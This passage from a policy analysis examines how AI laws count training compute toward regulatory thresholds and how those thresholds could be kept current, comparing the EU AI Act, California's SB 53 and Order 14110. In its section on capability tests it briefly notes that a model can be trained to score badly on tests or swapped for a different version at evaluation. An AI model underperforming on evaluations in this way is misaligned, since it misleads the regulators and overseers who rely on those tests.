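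Efficiency causes the most trouble for laws that would forbid training above a threshold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI study, examines a possible international agreement of that kind. The agreement would work only if models trained below the threshold stayed harmless, so governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The system would break down if one consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett therefore thinks a pause lasting more than a few months would also need restrictions on research into better methods. His range for the rate of progress, 3-fold to 60-fold, takes its upper end from Scher's estimate, so it adds no independent evidence, but his conclusion holds at the lower end too, though the breakdown would take longer.

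None of the laws now in force bans training, and the EU and California say they target the most advanced models. Given that aim, efficiency gains are not the reason the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds become outdated. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points instead to the growth of training runs and notes that the EU threshold stays fixed because the Act contains no formula for adjusting it.

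The harms that lawmakers cite, such as help with biological weapons, depend on what a model can do, even if better models exist. If a leading model trained with 7 × 10^27 operations turned out in December 2026 to have a dangerous ability of this kind, a developer could build an equally capable one without crossing California's threshold roughly two and a half to four years later at the slower rates of progress, or a year to a year and a half later at the faster ones. California's legislators have said they may need new legislation for models behind the frontier, and the escape time is an estimate of how long they would have to pass it.

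## Which computation each law counts and which it misses

Developers usually build a model in several stages. They pre-train it, generate artificial text to train it further, improve it by trial and error, and keep updating it after release. Whether the model exceeds a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations depends on which of these stages the law counts. The EU specifies this in detail, California covers it in one sentence, and Biden's executive order did not address it.

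### The counting rules

In an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says providers should generally count all the computation that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. This rule builds on Recital 111 of the AI Act, which includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. If it isn't publicly accessible, the provider must count the computation used to generate it, including any samples that were discarded. Suppose a model generates 100 samples of equal length and its developer trains it further on the best ten. The parameter method gives 200 units for generation, at two per sample for the forward pass, and 60 for training, at six per sample. Counting generation therefore raises the total for this stage from 60 units to 260, more than four times as much.

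Providers don't have to count the computation spent on tests of the model, such as red-teaming, or on failed experiments, since only the staff learn from those experiments. They can also leave out the computation used to generate public synthetic data, because nobody may be able to tell that data apart from other public text.

The broad rule applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 criterion, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, providers count only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters. Generating synthetic data apparently doesn't count toward this criterion, which helps small developers.

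California's much shorter rule, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, counts the computation used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." by the developer. It doesn't mention synthetic data, failed experiments or distillation. The New York and Illinois laws count computation in much the same way.

Order 14110 covered models "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations, but did not define which computation counted as training. The order also told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* describes. That definition could have filled the gap, but the department never finished its rule.

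| Computation | EU guidelines, for 10^25 | California's SB 53 | Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Not specified |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, with discarded samples | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Training the large model used in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not specified |
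| Running the model for users | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The American laws count both integer and floating-point operations, while the AI Act counts only floating-point ones. The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally whatever their numerical precision, but the annex doesn't mention integers. Today's large models train mostly with floating-point arithmetic, so the difference matters little in practice so far.

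Under SB 53, a developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 test. So a startup seems to have no duties under the law if it downloads a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and uses another 9 × 10^25 to improve it, even though the total is 2.4 × 10^26. In the EU, the same startup would become the provider of the modified model because it used more than a third of the original compute.

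In the EU, the count of the original developer's training compute continues after a model's release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task such as a maths problem, a checker scores the result, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts and updating the parameters both take computation.

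In reinforcement learning, generating the training data can take far more computation than learning from it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so a rule that counted only the learning step would have included 0.2% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the positions were tailored to the program's ability at the time and would have been much less useful for training another program. The Commission's general rule also counts both, and SB 53's reference to computing "for" reinforcement learning probably covers both too.

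For language models, the stages after pre-training used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 1% as much compute to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B as to pre-train it. With DeepSeek-R1, the share of these later stages rose to about a fifth, which Erben and colleagues say they would not have predicted a year earlier.

While post-training is such a small share of a model's compute, a developer can expand it greatly without adding much to the total. If post-training takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%, whereas increasing pre-training tenfold raises the total almost tenfold. But once the two stages use about the same amount of compute, another tenfold increase in post-training makes the total more than five times as large.

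In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released that August, than for GPT-4.5, released in February. GPT-5 was still the more capable model. According to Epoch, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model instead of pre-training a larger one. Epoch expected this to be temporary, because post-training can't keep growing for long without much more compute.

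OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If pre-training GPT-5 took, hypothetically, 2 × 10^25 operations, its post-training would have had to take more than 4.4 × 10^25, over twice as much, for its total to exceed GPT-4.5's.

If these estimates are roughly right, GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, was above the EU threshold but below the American one, so it would not have been a frontier model under SB 53 even with all its reinforcement learning counted. But the estimate for GPT-4.5 could be too low, and in that case GPT-5 might have been above 10^26 too.

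Some training stages make a noticeable difference with almost no compute, so a more complete count would still miss their effect. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, gave its model Tülu 405B a round of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the underlying model. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. They call this gain marginal, but warn that similar methods can greatly improve particular skills, including some that matter for systemic risk.

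Erben and colleagues also propose that providers need not track in detail any techniques that together use less than 20% of the training compute. This exemption would reduce paperwork, but the later stages of DeepSeek-R1's training would be right at the 20% limit. If a provider also left exempt techniques out of its total, it could report a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations at about 9.7 × 10^24, below the EU threshold. As a safeguard, Erben and colleagues would let the regulator ask for any technique to be counted. The Commission's annex has no such exemption.

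### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute, because the teacher's developer has already used the compute needed to develop that ability.

The Commission counts the compute used to run a teacher model to produce private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose a hypothetical teacher took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and uses a trillion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating two trillion tokens of private text takes 4 × 10^24 operations. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on that text takes another 3.6 × 10^23.

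| What goes into the student's total | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student only | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Plus generating the text (EU guidelines) | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Plus training the teacher | 5 × 10^26 |

The student model is below the EU threshold under the Commission's rule, but would be 50 times above it if the teacher's training compute counted, a far larger difference than any other choice in the guidelines makes.

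There are good reasons to leave out the teacher's training. One teacher can produce text for hundreds of students, and counting its full training compute for each of them would place very weak models in the strictest class. Developers often can't know how much compute a teacher used. Erben and colleagues point to UltraFeedback, a public collection of training data made with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. They also think it would be hard to work out how much a teacher's compute adds to a student's ability.

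They would go further than the Commission and exclude the computation used to generate synthetic text that other models could reuse. They argue that such text is like any other data set, and that a developer that makes its own data should be treated the same as one that buys it. They acknowledge that Recital 111 suggests otherwise, because it lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose computation counts. They would count the teacher model's computation when its signals are specific to the model being trained, as when the teacher provides its probabilities for each possible next word.

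For these reasons, adding the teacher's compute would be impractical, but a capable student model can still pose the risks the laws are meant to address. The first version of New York's RAISE Act addressed this gap with a distillation test, but lawmakers dropped it.

In the EU, the definition of a model's lifecycle might cover some student models. The Commission interprets "model" broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. If a provider distils its own systemic-risk model, the Commission could argue that the student is a later stage of the same model. That argument is weaker if the student had its own large pre-training run, and it fails if another company trained the student.

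### Computation at the time of use

Inference is the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. A developer or user can often get better results by using more computation at this stage, for example by letting the model reason at length or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem in 20% of attempts, and a test can show whether a solution works. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one succeeds about 89% of the time. The extra attempts don't change the model's parameters, so they add no training compute. However, this method needs a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, and it doesn't help if the model can never solve the problem.

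A training threshold can't capture this improvement, and adding inference to the total would hardly help. Writing a 10,000-token answer with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 8 × 10^15 operations. A thousand attempts take 8 × 10^18, roughly a five-millionth of the model's training compute. The total for all users could become very large, but it would mainly measure how much the model is used.

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that a shift from scaling pre-training to scaling inference could undermine governance by training-compute thresholds. His argument depends on where developers use the inference. If they use it mainly after release, a model's ability depends partly on how much someone pays to run it, so regulators can infer less about that ability from training compute. This could also have benefits, because the first systems to match human experts might be too expensive to run in large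 numbers, and open weights would be less useful to people who couldn't afford the inference.

Ord finds the effects less clear when developers use inference during training. A model that reasons at length can produce better answers than it would give quickly, and a developer can train the next version to give those answers directly. Repeating this could restart rapid progress through training. Ord's distinction is close to the one in the Commission's counting rule, which counts inference towards the 10^25 threshold when it produces private training data but not when it serves a customer.

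Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a September survey of ways to govern AI at the time of use, finds that neither the AI Act's threshold nor Order 14110 dealt with inference. Ansari lists four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller existing model;
- reusing parts of existing models;
- expanding an existing model;
- spending unusually large amounts on inference.

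The EU's rule already covers much of the first two, since it counts fine-tuning and the compute behind any weights that a developer builds into a new model. The fourth needs no additional training. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in one design might need only 10^24 in another that reasons longer or makes more attempts.

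Ansari proposes supervising how people run models. The survey rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring use, verifying what is running and enforcing limits, and finds that major companies already operate the basic technology for fifteen of them. For example, cloud companies could check the identity of customers who run models, as some researchers have proposed for customers who train them. Supervision is harder for running models than for training them, because requests are numerous, small and often automated, and monitoring them intrudes on privacy.

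The count of fifteen is less encouraging than it seems, because a mechanism gets the top rating when its technology is in commercial use, even if it is not yet reliable enough for a regulator. Ansari finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a state that runs models itself and wants to evade control. The ratings also rest largely on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

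Erben and colleagues defend training thresholds that leave out inference. They argue that the thresholds are meant for developers, whereas inference techniques are mostly applied downstream. They would count the computation when a developer builds the same techniques into training. They also note that the Commission can designate dangerous models below the threshold. Together with this power, a count that includes post-training should still catch the leading models.

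This is a fairly good defence of the EU's system. Leading developers can combine large training runs with heavy inference, so smaller models don't overtake theirs just by running for longer. GPT-5, a leading model trained with comparatively modest compute, was probably still above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The defence is weaker for the three American states, which can't designate models and whose higher threshold may have missed GPT-5. As the largest training runs grow, that threshold is less likely to miss another leading model, but a model behind the frontier can still gain a dangerous ability through inference without its developer reporting anything.

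### Changing the count without changing the number

An official who can't change a threshold may still be able to change what developers count towards it. Dogwood, another invented company, offers a model in the EU. It used 7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and 10^24 for reinforcement learning. It also used 2.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data and 3 × 10^24 on failed experiments.

| Counting rule | Dogwood's total | Above 10^25? |
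|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning only | 8 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus private synthetic data (current guidelines) | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Plus failed experiments | 1.35 × 10^25 | Yes |

If the Commission excluded reusable synthetic data, as Erben and colleagues prefer, Dogwood would lose its presumption of systemic risk. If it instead counted failed experiments, the law would cover more companies. For example, the counted compute of a competitor with the same experiments but no synthetic data would rise from 8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25. The threshold in Article 51 would remain 10^25 in both cases.

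The current rule lets Dogwood lower its total without making the model any less capable. If it published its synthetic data, the computation used to generate that data would apparently no longer count, and the total would fall to 8 × 10^24.

Two reasonable rules for counting the compute of a model built from other models can differ by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission counts the compute used to train all ten, which gives 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which gives 9 × 10^24, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They concede that developers could use their rule to hide compute, and would reconsider it if that happened.

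Apart from distillation and combined models, most changes to the rule would move a model's total by less than a factor of two or so. They would matter little for a model at 10^27 but could determine whether one close to 10^25, such as Mistral Large, crosses the threshold.

The Commission can revise its counting rule much more easily than the threshold, because the rule is in guidelines, which it can change without a delegated act. The Commission has reserved the right to change its list of exclusions as technology develops. Changing the rule also attracts less attention, since the threshold stays the same.

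Guidance is a limited way to revise the rules because it doesn't bind the courts. Guidance that excluded all synthetic data, for example, would be hard to reconcile with Recital 111. A new rule could also disrupt plans already under way. Erben and colleagues describe a provider that chooses a training technique outside the definition and expects to have no systemic-risk duties. If the definition changes before release, the provider has to reconsider whether to release the model.

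In California, no agency can settle the question by regulation. If Dogwood trained a model ten times larger by the same method, its total would be 8 × 10^25 without synthetic data and 1.05 × 10^26 with it. SB 53 doesn't specify which figure applies, so Dogwood would have to decide for itself whether it was a frontier developer until a court or the Legislature resolved the matter.

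## Ways to keep a threshold current

A new counting rule can move a borderline model across a threshold, but it can't keep up with training runs that grow four- to fivefold a year. Lawmakers can instead have an official or a formula update the threshold regularly, or they can make the law depend less on training compute.

### The study for the Joint Research Centre

Erben and colleagues have worked out the most detailed plan for revising the EU's threshold. Speaking for themselves and not for the Commission, they recommend that the EU:

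- raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations;
- use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability;
- review it twice a year.

The regulator that enforces the AI Act would carry out the reviews with help from technical experts. In each review, it would check how many models the threshold covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and how much algorithmic efficiency has improved. It would also have to plan for future growth, because the compute used in the largest runs roughly doubles every six months, and a threshold that suits current models would be too low by the end of that period.

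The range of 10 to 20 models is not based on a calculation. Erben and colleagues write that a market analysis of the leading developers should determine the exact number, and that the regulator must have enough resources to oversee that many models.

They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number also covers old models that used their compute inefficiently. Suppose the Commission cut the threshold to 3 × 10^24 to cover DeepSeek-V3. It would then also cover Falcon 180B, an older and much weaker model that took about 3.8 × 10^24 by the parameter method. A cut-off date would exclude Falcon but complicate the law.

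The study's plan assumes that leading developers keep increasing their training compute. It would fail if they stopped building larger base models and instead improved existing ones with post-training that used little compute, because capabilities would then rise while total training compute hardly changed. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this, but GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, was later a partial example.

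### Three ways to organise the changes

Erben and colleagues compare three designs, all of which developers could influence by choosing what to disclose and when.

| Design | How the threshold changes | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tied to the largest run | By formula, for example to a tenth of the largest known run | Developers can't be sure of the future threshold, and the formula ignores gains in efficiency |
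| Fixed review dates | By decision once or twice a year, after consulting industry and experts | Companies can time their projects around the dates, and a breakthrough may come between them |
| Continuous assessment | By decision of a permanent expert body whenever it sees a need | The body needs many skilled staff and clear procedures, and companies may face new duties at short notice |

The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, but its detailed chapter leans towards continuous assessment. These are compatible if a permanent body carries out the reviews and can call an extra one after a breakthrough, which the summary allows. Erben and colleagues favour a permanent body because its staff would build up expertise that a committee that meets occasionally would lack. They think this is worth some extra uncertainty for companies.

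In the EU, half-yearly changes would also strain the legal procedure. Because a delegated act can take six months to enter into force, a threshold adopted in January might start to apply in July, just as the Commission adopted the next one. The Commission could perhaps avoid this by putting several dated increases into one act, but nobody has tested whether Article 51(3) allows that.

### A tenth of the largest run

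*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 standard as one that is meant to rise over time, so that it affects only a few leading systems. None of the laws that use 10^26 makes it rise automatically. A formula would:

threshold = largest known training run ÷ 10

A threshold could be set at one tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the largest run a year later took 4.5 times as much, or 2.25 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2.25 × 10^26 without anyone deciding to raise it.

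Unlike a fixed threshold, the formula would keep the number of newly covered models fairly steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that from 2025 to 2028, developers will release about 14 to 16 models a year trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That is roughly the number Erben and colleagues want to cover.

A single unusual run could still move the threshold a long way. Measured against Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. The release of xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025 would have raised it to about 4.6 × 10^25, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B would have dropped below it. To reduce such jumps, Erben and colleagues suggest following the growth trend across leading models instead of the single largest run.

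A bigger problem is that the developer of the largest run may not disclose its compute. The regulator then has to rely on outside estimates, and Epoch's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The table shows how such errors would affect a smaller company whose model was trained with 10^26 operations. In the first three rows, the largest run actually used 5 × 10^26 operations.

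| What happens | Largest run, as the regulator sees it | Threshold | Is the smaller company's model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer discloses its compute | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Outsiders estimate 2.2 times too low | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Outsiders estimate 2.2 times too high | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | No |
| Another developer keeps a run of 2 × 10^27 secret | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Yes, though with full disclosure it would not be |

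The threshold could be anywhere from 2.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, almost a fivefold range, even though the largest run is the same in each case.

When a threshold rises with the largest known training run, the leading developer can influence which models are regulated by choosing what to disclose. Hiding a huge run doesn't exempt the model itself, which is above the threshold anyway, but it keeps the threshold low and leaves smaller competitors with duties they would otherwise escape. Announcing the run raises the threshold and may free the developer's own mid-sized models. Erben and colleagues warn that a company could raise the threshold this way without ever releasing the model it announced.

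The Commission is better placed than most regulators to tie a threshold to the largest training run, because providers have to report the compute of models above the EU threshold. But if it published a threshold of exactly one tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply by ten and learn how much compute the leading developer used. To avoid this, it could round the threshold or base it on the third-largest run. California's Department of Technology would have to rely on outside estimates. The withdrawn US export rule had a similar weakness, because its threshold moved with the compute of the most advanced open-weight model.

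The EU's Digital Services Act shows that a self-adjusting threshold can work when it is tied to a public measure. Its threshold of 45 million monthly users is about 10% of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it when the population changes by 5% or more. Whether an adjustment is due depends on official statistics, which platforms cannot alter.

The formula also does not help cover efficient models. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 operations to train, so it would have been below the threshold even if the threshold had been based on Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and any larger run would have made the threshold higher still.

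### Choosing something else to measure

Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to replace compute with a different measure altogether. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy sorts possible thresholds into four groups, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the money or compute used to build the model, the model's properties (such as its test scores), or the model's impact (such as its number of users).

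One recommendation is to start from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare startups can use company size, one worried about cyberattacks can use tests of hacking ability, and one worried about society depending on a model can count the model's users. Lawmakers should then consider when the figure can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

| | Training compute | Spending on AI research | Capability tests | Number of users |
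|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows it | Before training, as an estimate | Before training, from its budget | Once there is a model to test | After release |
| Who else can check it | Cloud companies, in part | Auditors | Outside testers with access to the model | Few people, if the weights are public |
| Who would update it | Legislature or regulator, often | Legislature or regulator, less often | Experts who maintain the tests | Legislature or regulator, perhaps in line with population |

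Without outside checks, companies may decide for themselves that a law doesn't apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI law that left this decision to companies, and say such laws can fail when many companies do nothing.

### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) proposes attaching the duties to companies instead of models. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a law could instead count only spending on compute.

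One argument for basing the threshold on a company's spending is that frontier AI companies change much more slowly than their models do, so lawmakers would have to update the threshold less often. Legislators without technical training can also follow a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods.

A developer-based law also avoids having to define which operations count as training or when an updated model becomes a new one. Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that even a self-adjusting threshold has problems if it applies to "the AI model". Researchers are working on systems that keep learning after release, and such a system would never have a final version to measure.

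A law that covers the whole company can also address dangers that have little to do with any single model. A foreign government may steal a powerful but poorly guarded training method, or an employee may sabotage the company's safety systems unnoticed. The company may also combine many small models into one system that is more dangerous than any of them.

However, a spending threshold may need updating almost as often as a compute threshold. If research budgets grow threefold a year, the same rate as hardware spending on the largest training runs, a company that spends $100 million now will spend $1 billion in about 25 months. Growth in training runs cancels out a tenfold increase in a compute threshold only somewhat sooner, in 17 to 20 months. Ball and Ramakrishnan would reply that few companies will ever have such budgets, which is plausible but unproven.

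The obvious way to evade the law is to split spending among several companies so that none reaches $1 billion. American banking and labour law already deal with this by treating companies under common control as one, and SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect attempts to be easy to spot because few companies are at the frontier. Relabelling research may be harder to detect. Their sample definition covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of broad, human-like abilities, and a company could claim that a project had a narrower aim.

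The more serious weakness of a developer-based law is that it would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help people make biological weapons, and they admit they have no very good answer. They think society would then need to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

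Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of general measures of company size because these can miss small companies with influential models, such as DeepSeek. Such measures can also cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on spending on AI research leaves out those large companies but can still miss the small ones. Birch, the invented company with $50 billion in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, would pass the $1 billion threshold by spending just over 2% of its revenue on AI research. Alder, whose larger model cost about $250 million to train, probably would not pass it.

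### Testing for capability

Capability tests are a more direct measure of what lawmakers care about than an operation count is, but Erben and colleagues list several reasons they are hard to use as a threshold. Scores depend on how testers phrase the questions, and a failed test doesn't prove a model lacks an ability, since the testers may not have found how to bring it out. A developer can train a model to score badly, or submit a different version from the one it releases. Combining many tests into one score makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

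Tests also go out of date. One of the study's examples, a language test called SuperGLUE, appeared in 2019, and models had surpassed its human baseline by early 2021. A law that relied on such tests would need experts to replace them regularly, just as a compute threshold needs someone to update its number.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if a law applies only to models with known dangerous abilities, a developer that looks for such abilities risks taking on duties that a less careful competitor avoids. The public still depends largely on developers to find these dangers, so the law would discourage the research it needs most.

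Heim and Koessler, like Bommasani and colleagues, prefer to use a compute threshold as a first filter. This removes much of this problem, because the developer has to test its model whatever it expects to find. The developer would still have a reason to test badly, so outside testers would have to repeat at least some of the work.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the compute threshold based on test results. An expert panel would meet regularly and adjust the threshold when a new model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. For example, if a level that used to take 10^26 operations now took 2.5 × 10^25, the panel might cut the threshold to a quarter. The proposal includes a large safety margin because current tests are imprecise, and it does not specify which tests to use.

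This method was designed for a global pause on training above the threshold, in which a missed model could be disastrous. One of its designers works for PauseAI, which campaigns for such a pause. A law aimed at the 10 to 20 most advanced models has less reason to copy the method, since lowering the threshold that far would also cover many older models that can't do what the new model can.

### Counting users

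The number of users is a good measure of harm that grows with use, such as many businesses failing at once because they rely on the same faulty model. It doesn't measure the danger of a single misuse well, because one person with a capable enough model could do great damage. Nobody knows the number before release, so a law can't use it to decide who must protect a model during training or test it before launch.

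Developers could report fewer customers by selling through other companies and counting each of those as one. Developers of open-weight models may not know how many people use their models. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that governments develop their own ways of monitoring the market. Such monitoring would also make it easier to apply the EU's presumption that a model has high impact once it reaches 10,000 business users.

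### Combining measures

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that no single measure suits every purpose and advise against using compute alone. They point to the EU, which combines its compute threshold with designation. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider mixed tests, which they regard as a sensible intermediate step. A law might cover companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and also spend a certain amount on AI research, or companies that meet either condition.

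When a law sets thresholds for both compute and spending, joining them with "and" or "or" can greatly change which companies it covers. Suppose the thresholds are 10^26 operations to train a model and $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Alder has trained a model above the compute threshold but spends only $400 million a year, while Birch spends $2 billion but has trained no model that large. Neither company would have any duties if the law required meeting both thresholds, but both companies would be covered if meeting one were enough.

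A law that applies only above both a compute threshold and a spending threshold can still work with an outdated compute figure, because the spending test excludes smaller companies. SB 53 does this for its heavier duties, using revenue instead of spending. But such a law can miss a dangerous model that falls below either threshold. A law that requires only one of the two conditions misses fewer models, but it covers too many once either figure is outdated. Combining measures therefore reduces the need for updates only if lawmakers accept one of these errors.

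### The cost of frequent change

Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer plans its computing infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, which takes 2 to 6 months. Up to 18 months can therefore pass between the first plans and a finished model. With half-yearly reviews, the threshold could change three times in that period. A company might choose a model's size to stay below the threshold and then find that it had to hire testers and improve its security before release.

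Regulators can reduce this uncertainty and still change the threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, based on the growth of training compute. If the threshold were 10^26 in January, a regulator could announce a likely range of 2 × 10^26 to 2.2 × 10^26 for July and 4 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 for the following January. A law could also apply the threshold in force on the day training began, much as SB 1047 used the computing prices of that day. It could also set a minimum period between changes, with an exception for emergencies.

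Reviewing the threshold more than twice a year would bring little benefit. In six months the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2 to 2.2, which is about the average error in Epoch's estimates of compute from test scores. A regulator that relied on such estimates and changed the threshold every month would mostly be reacting to errors.

Every review also gives companies and governments a chance to lobby. Under the study's plan, the Commission would hear requests like those of France and Germany twice a year. The companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, because few others can afford the experiments that show how much compute a new method saves at the largest scale. Without independent experiments, the regulator depends on figures from companies that want a particular answer. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for some experiments themselves,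 training models with and without a particular technique to measure its effect.

A legislature could write future increases in the threshold into the law. Companies would know the threshold years ahead, nobody would have to disclose anything for it to be updated, and lobbyists would have only one chance to influence it. But the legislature would have to guess correctly how fast training runs will grow. Suppose a law starts at 10^26 operations when the largest run takes 5 × 10^26, and raises the threshold 4.5-fold every year. If the largest runs only double each year, they reach 4 × 10^27 after three years, while the threshold reaches 9.1 × 10^27 and no longer covers any model.
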